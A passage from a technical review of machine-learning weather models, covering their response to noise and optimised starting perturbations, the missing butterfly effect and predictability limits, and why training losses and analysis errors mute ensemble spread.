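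The global pressure errors suggest convergence. With little noise, their distribution widened during the forecast, as it normally does. With 20 per cent noise or more, it narrowed, so the network was removing errors faster than it was adding new ones.

Noise with a non-zero mean broke the model within a few steps. Lizerbram and colleagues suspect the standardisation step, which subtracts a fixed mean from each variable and divides by a fixed standard deviation, so a shifted input is no longer centred on zero. Their shifts were also very large. The smallest was 2 per cent of the variable's mean, which for sea-level pressure is about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth.

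A separate experiment replaced the whole starting state with random numbers, drawn from four different distributions and scaled to match ERA5. Most variables turned into smooth, coherent weather within 84 hours. Surface pressure kept most of its randomness, and relative humidity at 100 hPa kept some negative values, which are physically impossible. The experiment tests convergence but cannot measure robustness, because a forecast that starts from random numbers has no correct answer.

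Lehmann and colleagues compared several models in the same way over much longer rollouts. They added noise equal to one full standard deviation of each variable, ran each model in six-hour steps, and tracked the distance from a rollout without noise. They also started four of the models from pure noise. The table compares these results with the same models' stability in two-year rollouts from 1 January 2024. SFNO, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, is the network design behind FourCastNetv2.

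| Model | Two-year rollout | Noise of one standard deviation | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No blow-up; keeps its seasons except in some variables at 100 hPa | Returns to realistic weather | Realistic weather |
| SFNO | No blow-up; keeps its seasons | Returns to realistic weather | Realistic weather |
| Pangu-Weather | No blow-up, but near-surface temperature loses its seasons after about four months | Noise shrinks, but the fields become unphysical | Not tested |
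| GraphCast | Blows up after 10 to 15 months | Distance grows exponentially from early on | Unstructured noise |
| AIFS Single | 500 hPa height blows up near the poles after three weeks; other variables much later or not at all | Mixed; fields badly disturbed | Unstructured noise |

Over the first ten days, the distance between the noisy and clean rollouts fell as the model removed part of the noise, then rose as the rollouts drifted into different weather. With Aurora and SFNO, the distance eventually levelled off. This means that the two rollouts had separated completely, not that they had converged. Both were realistic, but they were no more alike than weather from the same season in two different years.

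Five Aurora rollouts, each started from different pure noise, support this reading. Near the surface, they differed from each other about as much as real weather varies, and higher up about a third as much. Aurora also turned a picture of a cat into plausible weather within about 50 steps, or 12.5 days. It converges to the range of normal weather for the season, which its time input determines. When Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January with a date stamp of 1 June, both drifted to June conditions within days.

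These results depend on the size of the noise. At ten standard deviations, SFNO's noisy and clean rollouts diverged rapidly, while for Aurora, AIFS and Pangu-Weather the distance between the two rollouts still settled at a constant value.

Long-run stability seems to have little bearing on whether a model can supply spread over the two weeks of an ordinary ensemble forecast. Lehmann and colleagues also ran AIFS-CRPS, the probabilistic version of AIFS, and its near-surface temperature began to blow up after 26 days on average, compared with 268 days for the deterministic AIFS Single. Yet ECMWF uses a model of this probabilistic kind for its operational learned ensemble. Pangu-Weather ran for two years without blowing up, but it damps random noise so strongly that the noise takes four days to recover.

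### What well-placed changes do

Noise tests change the starting state in random directions. Because a neural network is differentiable, researchers can instead calculate which changes to the starting state would most alter a chosen feature of the forecast. They use backpropagation, the same calculation used to adjust the network's weights during training. Here the weights stay fixed, and backpropagation gives the derivative of the chosen feature with respect to each input number.

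Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, applied this to cyclone Xynthia, which hit western Europe in February 2010. They used SFNO, the same design that had been robust to noise in the Florence test. Their target was the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead. They compared their results with an earlier study of the same storm that used an adjoint, a linearised physics-based model run backwards to find the same kind of derivative.

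Both methods showed that the forecast wind depended most on a narrow filament of moist air west of Portugal, inside the long plume of moisture that fed the storm, and on the wind in a nearby trough. Baño-Medina and colleagues then built a perturbation from the derivatives and scaled it to a plausible analysis error, at most about 1 °C in temperature and 1 metre per second in wind. The resulting change in kinetic energy grew from 5–25 m²/s² after 12 hours to 15–50 m²/s² after 36. An increase of 50 m²/s² would raise a wind of 20 metres per second to about 22.

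Reversing the sign of the perturbation produced almost the opposite change in the forecast, which is evidence that the linear approximation holds reasonably well over 36 hours. The same perturbation placed 20 degrees further west, outside the sensitive area, changed the forecast little or not at all. So a network can amplify a perturbation in one place and barely respond to the same perturbation in another.

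SFNO did not fully match the physics-based model, and the comparison was only qualitative because the two models have different variables, grids and starting data. SFNO depended heavily on the height of the pressure surfaces, which partly masked the influence of other variables. It was also sensitive to the upper atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this. Perturbing SFNO's starting state changed surface pressure less than in the physics-based study. If that were typical, an ensemble built this way could have a reasonable spread in wind but too little in pressure.

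The earlier *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tested whether differences travel through a network at physically plausible speeds. Hakim and Masanam added local disturbances to a steady average atmosphere in Pangu-Weather. The disturbances spread outwards much as they do in theory and observations, although the researchers had expected each one to have an immediate global effect, since nothing in the training prevents that. In one experiment, the researchers lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 metres over part of the North Pacific without adjusting the wind. Within an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second, and over six hours the flow turned until it ran nearly parallel to the height contours, the usual balance outside the tropics.

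Another of their experiments shows where the linear map fails. They placed weak low-pressure systems in the subtropical Atlantic and varied their strength. Those less than about 5 hPa deep did not intensify, while stronger ones rapidly became hurricanes. A linear map cannot have such a threshold, because doubling the perturbation always doubles the response. They did not compare these experiments directly with a physics-based model, so the results show that the responses are plausible but not that their size is right.

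The largest responses come from optimising the starting state with hindsight. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took 732 GraphCast forecasts from 2020 and repeatedly adjusted each starting state to bring the forecast closer to what had happened. This cut the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. The method can't be used in real time, but it shows that the right changes to the starting state can greatly alter a GraphCast forecast. When the same adjusted states went into Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21 per cent at best, so much of each adjustment compensated for GraphCast's own faults and only part of it corrected the analysis.

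A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), found both kinds of behaviour in one network. The optimised starting states can contain meaningless small-scale noise. Vonich and Hakim explain that the network can damp this noise in its first step, so it hardly affects the forecast error and the optimiser does not remove it. They had to add a penalty to keep it out. This damping seems to conflict with the exponential growth that Lehmann and colleagues saw in GraphCast, but Lehmann and colleagues used noise as large as the natural variability of the weather, whereas Vonich and Hakim made optimised changes to a real analysis in a coarser version of the model. A network may respond differently to small changes than to large ones.

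### Does robustness to noise rule out spread?

One argument that the network cannot supply spread is based on its robustness to noise. Random noise in the starting state hardly affects the accuracy of the forecast. On this argument, the noisy forecasts must therefore be nearly identical, and other small differences, including the errors in real analyses, must fade in the same way.

The step from accuracy to similarity is better than it looks. Let $e$ be the error of the unperturbed forecast and $p$ the change that a perturbation has caused by the same time. If the perturbations average to zero and the differences are still small enough to grow linearly, then

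$$E\|e + p\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + E\|p\|^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the perturbed forecasts, and the last term is their average squared distance from the unperturbed one. In a reliable ensemble, the two terms on the right are equal on average, because the perturbations have the same statistics as the real analysis errors. Over the first few days, the perturbed members should therefore have an RMSE about 41 per cent (a factor of √2) higher than the unperturbed forecast. If adding noise leaves the error unchanged, the noise has created very little spread.

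This makes a flat error curve a bad sign for an ensemble built from that noise, although the curve is a crude measure. A spread of half the correct size raises the RMSE by only 12 per cent, which could easily go unnoticed among 30 runs of one storm. Lizerbram and colleagues saw some promise for ensembles in the small variations between their tracks, but warned that the network tends to dampen variability. They did not compare the spread of the tracks with the track error.

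The argument fails when extended from random noise to other differences. In the toy map, one step shrinks noise by three quarters but stretches differences in one direction by 30 per cent. SFNO tolerated noise over the whole globe in the Florence test but amplified a change of about 1 °C in the right place in the Xynthia test. Winkler and Denhard point out that random noise need not grow in a physics-based model either, unless it lands where the air is unstable enough to overturn or it has had some days to organise into larger patterns. ECMWF uses singular vectors for much the same reason.

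Errors in a real analysis are correlated between grid points, since each analysis begins from a previous forecast that has already amplified some errors and damped others. They are also not the fastest-growing errors possible. Tests with independent noise therefore probably understate how fast a network's forecasts from two real analyses would diverge, and tests with perturbations optimised for growth overstate it. To find the actual rate, researchers have to start the network from states that differ as real analyses do and compare the spread with the error over many forecasts.

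The argument also assumes that spread can come only from the starting state, which is false for a probabilistic network such as AIFS ENS.

Growing differences between rollouts are not evidence of good spread either. GraphCast's rollouts separated quickly after Lehmann and colleagues added noise, but the noise had damaged the fields, so the distance between the rollouts did not reflect the uncertainty of the weather. Aurora's rollouts from pure noise were realistic and had plenty of spread near the surface, but contained no information about the weather on any particular date, so as an ensemble they would be little better than a sample of past years.

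A network can be sensitive without having the butterfly effect, in which smaller errors grow faster. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* reports that learned models lack this effect but are still chaotic, with differences that grow exponentially at the same rate whatever their initial size.

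## How tiny errors grow in learned and physics-based models

Meteorologists use "butterfly effect" for two different ideas, both from Edward Lorenz. In 1963 Lorenz showed that three simple equations can be so sensitive to their starting values that tiny differences grow exponentially. In 1969 he made the stronger argument that errors in the atmosphere grow faster the smaller they are, so even an almost perfect starting state would give a useful forecast for only about two weeks. Learned weather models are sensitive in the 1963 sense. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect* (2026), Selz and Craig tested whether six of them also have the 1969 property, the only one they call the butterfly effect. None had it in a physically consistent way.

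A network without the butterfly effect will produce too little ensemble spread if that effect causes much of the spread in today's forecasts. If ordinary sensitivity causes most of the spread, the network may not need the butterfly effect.

### Exponential growth and a finite limit

In the 1963 picture an error of any size doubles in the same time $T$. A forecast that starts with an error $e_0$ becomes useless when the error reaches some size $e_{\max}$, which takes

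$$t = T\log_2\frac{e_{\max}}{e_0}$$

If errors double once a day, halving the starting error always extends the useful forecast by one day, and cutting it a thousandfold extends it by about ten. Observations get harder to improve, but improving them would keep extending the forecast.

The 1969 argument depends on motions of many sizes acting on each other. An error in small eddies spoils the forecast of eddies twice as wide in roughly the time the wider ones take to turn over, which means to carry air across their own width. Suppose kinetic energy falls with wavenumber $k$ as $k^{-p}$. An eddy's speed is then about $\sqrt{k \cdot k^{-p}}$ and its width about $1/k$, so its turnover time is

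$$\tau \sim \frac{1/k}{\sqrt{k^{1-p}}} = k^{(p-3)/2}$$

With $p = 3$, eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, so confining the initial error to eddies half as wide always adds the same amount of forecast time, as in 1963. With $p = 5/3$, each halving of the width cuts the turnover time to 63 per cent. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies needs only 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … = 2.7 turnover times of the largest eddies to reach the largest eddies. An error that starts in eddies an eighth as wide as the largest needs 2.0, so perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add only 0.7 turnover times to the forecast.

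*Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025) gives unlimited predictability for a slope of $p = 3$ and a limit of about 14 days for $p = 5/3$. The real atmosphere has both slopes, with energy falling steeply at the scale of weather systems and more gently below about 400 kilometres.

The two-week figure predates Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from errors that doubled every five days in an early model. They also cite a criticism that Lorenz's 1969 equations leave out friction and the process that feeds storms outside the tropics, so the equations illustrate a limit but don't establish its length. Later estimates come mostly from twin experiments, in which researchers run one physics-based model several times from almost the same state and measure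 how long the forecasts take to lose all resemblance to one another. In models fine enough to simulate thunderstorms, that took about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

### From a cloud to the jet stream in three stages

Zhang and colleagues described in 2007 how a tiny error reaches the largest scales. The growth begins in convection, when warm, moist air rises in showers and thunderstorms. Condensing vapour releases latent heat, which drives the air further up, so a minute difference in temperature or humidity can decide whether a storm forms in a given place. Within 6 to 12 hours, two simulations that started nearly identical have completely different clouds.

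Each misplaced storm then pushes air outwards at cloud top and sends out gravity waves, which travel through layered air much as ripples travel over water. The Earth's rotation turns part of this outflow into balanced flow along the height contours. By this point the misplaced storm has produced a small error in the winds that steer weather systems.

In the third stage, that error grows as weather systems do, doubling about once a day and spreading to larger scales. It reaches the planetary waves after about two weeks. On average, operational forecasts skip the first two stages because their starting errors are already large at the scale of weather systems.

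### The six models and the reference

In a 2023 pilot study, Selz and Craig found the first sign that learned models lack this sequence. They compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. When they shrank ECMWF's starting perturbations a thousandfold, the perturbations grew very rapidly in ICON, but in Pangu-Weather they grew at almost the same slow rate as full-size ones. After three days, Pangu-Weather's difference kinetic energy (DKE) was about 100,000 times too small.

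The 2026 study repeated the test with Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet version 2, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast. All forecasts started at 00 UTC on 26 June 2021, when strong thunderstorms were active over North America. Selz and Craig took five members of ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations and cut their perturbations to 0.1 per cent. If the typical error in the analysed wind is 1 metre per second, the reduced perturbation is 1 millimetre per second. DKE depends on the square of the wind difference, so it started at a millionth of its present-day level. They gave every GenCast member the same noise so that only the starting states differed.

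Selz and Craig ran ICON on grids of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 kilometres. The 2.5-kilometre run simulates the rising air in large storms directly, while the coarser runs use a parametrization for deep convection. They treat the 2.5-kilometre run as the best available substitute for reality, but it takes so much computing that the study has one date and five members. They included the 80-kilometre version because learned models produce smoother fields than their grids would allow, and ICON at 80 kilometres has roughly as little small-scale energy as most of them. If smoothness alone removed the butterfly effect, that version should lose it too.

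All four versions reproduced the expected behaviour, though errors grew somewhat more slowly at first in the coarser ones. At 2.5 kilometres, difference kinetic energy (DKE) rose by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. If wind errors doubled once a day, DKE would only double in that time. The wind differences grew roughly 300-fold, reaching about a third of the size of today's analysis errors.

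Neural networks normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), but Selz and Craig also ran some of the learned models on ordinary processors (CPUs). Errors did not grow fast in Pangu-Weather, Aurora, or the CPU runs of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM. Errors grew faster at the start in GraphCast, GenCast, and the GPU runs of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, but this growth came from numerical noise. The table compares these two groups of runs with ICON on the six characteristics that Selz and Craig tested.

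| Characteristic | Measure | ICON | Runs without fast growth | Runs with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast early growth | DKE growth over 12 hours | Very fast | Slow, or a slight fall | Faster than normal, by widely varying amounts |
| Growth where it rains | Rain in the quarter of the globe with most DKE, relative to the quarter with least | Strong link | No close link | No close link |
| A pattern unlike today's ensembles | Correlation with the DKE map of ECMWF's ensemble | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Varies with the noise |
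| Growth begins at small scales | Wavelength with most DKE after 12 hours | Moves to the smallest scales the grid resolves | Moves to larger scales | Some move to smaller scales |
| Outflow drives the growth | Share of growth due to wind that spreads out or converges | Over half | 30 to 40 per cent | Under half |
| A limit to predictability | Time gained from ever smaller starting errors | 12 to 13 days | None | Weak signs in two models, 15 to 17 days in the others |

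A single date is weak evidence for a general claim, although a global forecast covers many weather situations at once and the differences are enormous. Other evidence also supports the claim. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* found no butterfly effect in networks trained on ERA5 or in networks trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model that does have the effect.

### Noise from the processor

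Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. A computer that keeps three significant digits records both 5.0031 and 5.0034 as 5.00, a rounding error far larger than the difference between them. Learned models use reduced precision on GPUs to save time, so rounding can disturb a forecast more than a perturbation of 0.1 per cent does. A GPU can also give slightly different results for two identical calculations, in which case two ensemble members would drift apart even if they started from exactly the same state.

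The clearest evidence that this caused the fast growth comes from changing the processor. When FourCastNet and NeuralGCM ran on a CPU, the fast early growth disappeared completely, so it cannot be a property of the weather. In GraphCast, the change reduced the uncertainty only about fivefold, and GenCast would not run on a CPU.

For those two models, Selz and Craig relied on how the differences looked. The differences were spread evenly across the map, whereas real early errors cluster where it rains. Their energy at small scales also stopped growing between 12 and 72 hours. Physical differences stop growing only when they saturate at twice the energy of the fields themselves. The noise levelled off at least ten times lower, so the members still had most of the small-scale flow in common.

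Part of the noise falls on larger scales, where it grows like any other error of that size. A forecast with noisy arithmetic can therefore seem to have a predictability limit without any of the processes that create one in ICON.

### Ten starting sizes and 45 days

Fast early error growth and a finite limit to predictability are closely linked, but three-day forecasts test only the growth. To test the limit, Selz and Craig ran each model for 45 days from ten sizes of starting perturbation, ranging from 100 per cent of ECMWF's estimate down to 0.1 per cent, with five members for each size. ICON at 2.5 kilometres needed too much computing for these runs, so they used the 20-kilometre version as the reference.

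They defined the predictability time as the time until global DKE reached a quarter of its final level in the 20-kilometre ICON forecasts. At that point, the typical wind difference between members is half that between two unrelated weather maps. The threshold is a choice, and a different one would give a different number of days.

With starting errors between 100 and 10 per cent, ICON's errors grew at a constant rate, so each reduction in the starting error lengthened the predictability time in line with the 1963 formula. Below 10 per cent, errors grew faster early on, and each further reduction added less time. The predictability time levelled off at 12 to 13 days in all the ICON versions tested.

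In Pangu-Weather, Aurora and the CPU runs of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the growth rate stayed constant down to the smallest starting errors, so each equal proportional reduction in error added the same amount of forecast time. If errors double once a day, reducing the starting error from 100 to 0.1 per cent adds about ten days, and another thousandfold reduction would add ten more. A researcher who used such a model to estimate what better satellites could do for forecasts would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of very accurate observations.

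Selz and Craig summarized the curve's shape with an index, $1 - m_1/m_0$, where $m_0$ is the number of forecast days gained per tenfold reduction in starting error when that error is large, and $m_1$ is the number gained when it is smallest. If the gains are 3 days and 0.3 days, the index is 0.9, which indicates a limit to predictability. The models without fast error growth had an index close to 0.

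The noisy runs scored much higher, because rounding errors do not shrink with the starting error. GraphCast's limit levelled off at about 15 days on a GPU and 17 on a CPU, and NeuralGCM's at about 17 on a GPU. FourCastNet's curve bent only below 0.2 per cent and GenCast's only below 0.5, which Selz and Craig consider too little to interpret. All these limits came later than ICON's and at smaller starting errors. Several of these models would score well on the index alone, but the other five characteristics show why those scores are misleading.

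### Does it matter for daily forecasts?

The butterfly effect probably matters very little to forecasts on an average day. An earlier study by Selz and colleagues estimated that it dominates only once starting errors fall to about 10 per cent of their present size. Above that level, errors already present at the scale of weather systems grow large before errors spreading from a misplaced thunderstorm can match them. Sidik (2023), in *AI meets its match*, also explains for a general audience that measurement errors are still too large for the butterfly effect to be the limiting factor.

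The learned models handle that ordinary growth well. From about 48 hours onwards, differences between forecasts grew at a similar rate in every model in the 2026 study, learned or physics-based. Given perturbations a thousandth of the normal size, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and the CPU runs produced uncertainty maps much like those of ECMWF's operational ensemble. Their response to a tiny error is a scaled-down version of their response to an ordinary one. This is unrealistic for tiny errors, but it is reassuring for ensemble forecasting, which has to deal with ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues started four probabilistic models on the same date and also found realistic growth at the largest scales.

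A similar growth rate does not guarantee the right amount of spread. The 2023 pilot study also ran Pangu-Weather with full-size perturbations. The network removed some of the differences during the first day, then grew the rest at about the normal rate. After three days ICON's DKE was 1.9 times as large as Pangu-Weather's, so Pangu-Weather's wind spread was about 27 per cent smaller. The ICON ensemble was not well calibrated itself, because it used no singular vectors or random changes to its physics in this test. Still, the first-day loss, which is separate from the butterfly effect, would affect a real forecast.

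The averages may not hold on some days. Selz and Craig name two situations in which errors from storms might matter for present-day forecasts. One is heavy convection over a continent, particularly North America, whose effects can spread downstream. The other is when a tropical cyclone moves towards the pole and turns into a mid-latitude storm, and its outflow meets the jet stream. Meteorologists often associate both with sudden drops in forecast quality. If errors from storms do matter in these cases, an ensemble of learned forecasts could have the right spread on average and still be overconfident on the days when users most need a warning. Selz and Craig raise this possibility but did not test it. A test would need many such cases, sorted by weather situation, because the usual seasonal average would hide this overconfidence.

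### Vonich and Hakim's case against the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim treat the missing butterfly effect as possible evidence about the atmosphere itself. In the study that cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86 per cent by adjusting starting states in hindsight, they extended the method to 32 days for 61 of the forecasts, one for every sixth day of 2020. They adjusted each starting state until the forecast followed ERA5 as closely as possible over that period. This required double-precision arithmetic, with about 16 digits, because at ordinary precision the method improved forecasts little beyond 14 days.

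The forecast pattern of 500 hPa height stayed useful for 27.5 days, by the common standard that forecast and real departures from normal correlate at 0.6 or higher. Skill remained statistically detectable until day 33. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors capped predictability at two weeks, no starting state should produce a forecast that follows the real atmosphere for that long. GraphCast's one-degree grid cannot represent a thunderstorm. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the small scales may affect the large ones only weakly, in which case the lack of fast error growth in learned models is "not necessarily a deficiency".

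The study included some sensible checks. The adjusted forecasts kept close to realistic variability for most variables, so smoothing alone does not explain GraphCast's better score. Twelve cases with MERRA-2, a separate reanalysis, gave similar results. Each starting state contains only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, which makes pure memorisation harder. The average adjustment was physically sensible because it strengthened the tropical overturning circulation, which other studies suggest is too weak in ERA5. Ordinary small differences in GraphCast also double about once a day, so small errors do grow in the model.

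This error growth also lets an optimiser change a forecast greatly by making small adjustments to the starting state. If a small change doubles every day, it is about 16,000 times larger after two weeks. Someone who already knows the next month's weather can search through millions of small adjustments for a combination that brings the forecast closer to what happened. Much of that improvement may only compensate for faults in the network, as the weaker results in Pangu-Weather suggested.

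Selz and Craig reply that error growth differs among the learned models, sometimes because of the processor used, and that the errors grow through the wrong physical processes. They conclude that conventional models are more reliable for this question. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't explain how GraphCast followed the real atmosphere for a month.

Vonich and Hakim offer a better explanation in their November 2026 follow-up. They left the starting state unchanged and added a small correction to some of GraphCast's weights for each of 36 starting dates in 2017. Changing 1,536 numbers, about 0.004 per cent of the network's parameters, cut the error at day ten by 71 per cent. A correction with 90,112 numbers cut it by 86 per cent. Over the whole ten days, a slightly larger correction cut the error by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for an adjusted starting state. A separate correction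 for each forecast day cut it by 87 per cent.

A tiny change to the network can therefore produce nearly all the improvement that a "better" analysis did. So a long, accurate forecast obtained in hindsight doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better picture of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day forecasts show a longer limit to predictability, because they cannot separate real correction from overfitting.

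They also tried to separate the two kinds of correction by accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The starting state's contribution to GraphCast's improvement in 500 hPa height fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The 31 per cent is a better estimate of the improvement a more accurate analysis could have given, although both networks were trained on ERA5 and may share its faults.

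The other half of their argument is that slow error growth in a network may reflect slow error growth in the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* found a counterexample using equations devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. This system has the butterfly effect. A network trained only on the slow variables forecast them well, but its errors grew about eight times more slowly than those of the true system.

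None of this proves that the limit is 12 or 13 days. Nobody can rerun a day's weather with one storm moved, so the evidence for a finite limit comes from theory and physics-based simulations, and even ICON at 2.5 kilometres only approximates the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim's original claim would gain much more support if someone could find, without knowing the outcome, starting states that gave month-long skill. They leave this as an open problem.

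## Why deterministic networks mute small differences

Deterministic weather networks shrink random noise, lose part of a realistic perturbation during the first day and amplify tiny perturbations far too slowly. Researchers have offered three explanations. One is the loss, the error measure that training minimises, because squared error favours an average of the possible outcomes. Another is error in the analyses that serve as training data. The newest is coarse-graining, the removal of small or fast motions, or of whole variables, from those data. The cause matters to ensemble developers because they can change the loss fairly easily, but better training data may take years to produce, if they can be produced at all.

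### The loss favours an average

Suppose that similar starting states in the training archive led to 10 °C half the time and to 20 °C the other half. A network that outputs either value has an average squared error of 50. If it outputs 15 °C, the error falls to 25, the lowest possible, although 15 °C never occurred. For any input $x$, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean $E[y \mid x]$, the average of all the outcomes $y$ that can follow from it. Some networks, including Pangu-Weather, minimise absolute error instead, so their best output is the median, which equals the mean when the outcomes lie symmetrically around it.

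Now run such a network from many starting states that sample the analysis uncertainty correctly. The law of total variance splits the true variance of the outcome into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{Var}\big(E[y \mid x]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first part is the variance of the average outcomes across starting states. The second is the variance that remains when the starting state is fixed, because the input leaves out things that affect the weather. A network that outputs conditional means reproduces only the first part, however good the starting states are.

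Suppose a difference in the starting state $x$ grows by a factor of 1.5 in one step, and processes missing from the input add random variation $\eta$ with variance 1, so the state after one step is $y = 1.5x + \eta$. The network that minimizes squared error predicts $1.5x$. If the starting states have variance 1, the true variance after one step is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, while the variance of the network's predictions is 2.25.

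| Starting spread | True spread after one step | Network's spread after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.015 |

With a starting spread of 1, the network's spread is 17 per cent too small after one step. The shortfall approaches 25 per cent over many steps because the variation the network omits at each step would also have grown. With a starting spread of 0.01, the network omits nearly all of the true spread, a result that looks much like the missing butterfly effect.

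Averaging weakens small features most. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, in *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, note that unpredictable waves cancel in the average, which smooths the forecast. If a wave's strength is known but its position has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of $s$ radians, averaging over the possible positions multiplies its strength by $e^{-s^2/2}$. When the standard deviation is 100 kilometres, a 4,000-kilometre wave keeps 99 per cent of its strength and a 400-kilometre wave keeps 29 per cent, because the same distance is a larger fraction of the shorter wave. If two starting states differ slightly in the strength of the shorter wave, averaging also reduces that difference to 29 per cent.

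Selz and Craig found that FourCastNet version 2 already had too little wind energy at wavelengths of 2,000 kilometres. In most of the other learned models they tested, energy fell below that of ECMWF's model between 1,000 and 500 kilometres. GenCast, which samples outcomes instead of averaging them, retained its energy at wavelengths down to about 300 kilometres. But they attribute the smoothness only partly to the training loss, since networks with too little capacity and coarse internal grids also smooth the forecast.

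### Changing the loss changes the spread

If averaging causes the muting, then the muting should get stronger when a network is trained to forecast further ahead, because less of the weather is predictable at longer range. Brenowitz and colleagues tested this in 2024 with SFNO. They first trained it on single six-hour steps, then continued training on longer rollouts, adding up the squared errors of all the steps. They compared versions trained over 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps, the longest of which covers nearly three days.

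They scored every version with lagged ensembles, the staggered-start method they also used to compare GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They added no artificial perturbations, so differences in spread had to come from the networks. As the training rollouts lengthened, the error of a single forecast of temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) fell substantially, but the CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean improved much less. For a given error of the ensemble mean, the spread dropped with each extension of the rollout, moving away from the roughly one-to-one relation in the lagged ensemble of ECMWF's physics-based model. Training over many steps had much the same effect as averaging an ensemble. NVIDIA released the 11-step version as FourCastNet v2-small.

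Like the loss, the model's internal resolution affected spread. SFNO reduces its quarter-degree input to a coarser internal grid, and Brenowitz and colleagues varied the reduction from sixfold to none. Finer internal grids produced more spread for a given error in several variables, but forecast accuracy did not improve much. Training on 64 graphics processors took about 7 hours with a sixfold reduction and 89 hours with none, so most developers would have chosen the coarser grid.

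*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) changes the training loss. Squared error penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the forecast put it and once where it actually was, so a network can reduce its error by weakening the storm. The new loss separates the error due to misplaced features from the error due to features of the wrong strength, which removes the reward for weakening them. Retraining GraphCast with this loss improved its effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 kilometres and also improved its ensemble spread. The network remained deterministic, so much of its original smoothness came from the loss. Other losses avoid the conditional mean by scoring several sampled outcomes together.

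### Errors in the training analyses

Selz and Craig trace the problem to the training data. Learned models train on analyses, whose errors are about 1,000 times as large as the perturbations in Selz and Craig's experiments. Two inputs that differ by a thousandth of the analysis error are consistent with almost the same range of true states. The average of the weather that follows is also almost the same, so a perfectly trained deterministic network should give similar forecasts for both inputs.

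Statisticians know a version of this problem as attenuation bias, or errors in variables. Suppose that a true quantity $x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$ leads to an outcome $y = \beta x$, but the training data contain only $x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an independent error with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The errors make the inputs more spread out without changing the outcomes, so the best-fitting line is too flat. Its slope is

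$$\beta_{\text{learned}} = \frac{\beta}{1 + (\sigma_\varepsilon/\sigma_x)^2}$$

Errors in a model's inputs make the slope it learns too shallow, a bias the astronomer Yuan-Sen Ting encounters when estimating the properties of stars from noisy spectra. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives a formula for the bias and explains that it does not depend on the number of training examples. The learned slope is 99 per cent of the true one if the real variations in the input are ten times as large as the errors, 90 per cent if they are three times as large, and 50 per cent if they are equal. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, found the same percentages for a neural network with more than 4,000 parameters, trained on the relation $y = 2x$ with noisy inputs. Penalising large weights,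 a common way to stop a network from fitting noise, made no difference.

The ratio of signal to error depends on scale. Suppose that large weather systems produce wind variations of 10 metres per second and small ones produce variations of 1 metre per second. At both scales, the analysis error is 1 metre per second and real differences grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. A network fitted to these analyses would learn a growth factor of 1.49 for the large scale and 0.75 for the small one, so small-scale differences that grow in the atmosphere would shrink in the network.

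This arithmetic overstates the effect in practice, because the training target is an analysis too. Independent errors in the target would not bias the slope. But Ting's derivation assumes that the errors in input and target are independent of each other, and in a reanalysis they are not, because each analysis inherits some error from the one before. If the target's error includes $c$ times the input's error, the learned slope becomes

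$$\beta_{\text{learned}} = \frac{\beta\sigma_x^2 + c\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

For the small scale above, the learned growth factor is 0.75 if no error carries over ($c = 0$) and 1.0 if $c = 0.5$. If the error evolves as a real difference would ($c = 1.5$), the network learns the correct factor of 1.5. ERA5 assimilates observations in 12-hour windows, so two states an hour apart usually come from the same stretch of a physics-based model run and share most of their error. The muting should therefore be weaker in networks with short time steps. Selz and Craig did not measure how much error carries over, so their argument explains why the muting could happen but not how strong it is.

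### Coarse-grained training data

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026) attributes the missing butterfly effect to what the training data leave out. The researchers varied the data but kept the network and the loss the same. They used the two-speed Lorenz equations, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motions. Each solver step covers 36 minutes under the usual conversion to atmospheric time.

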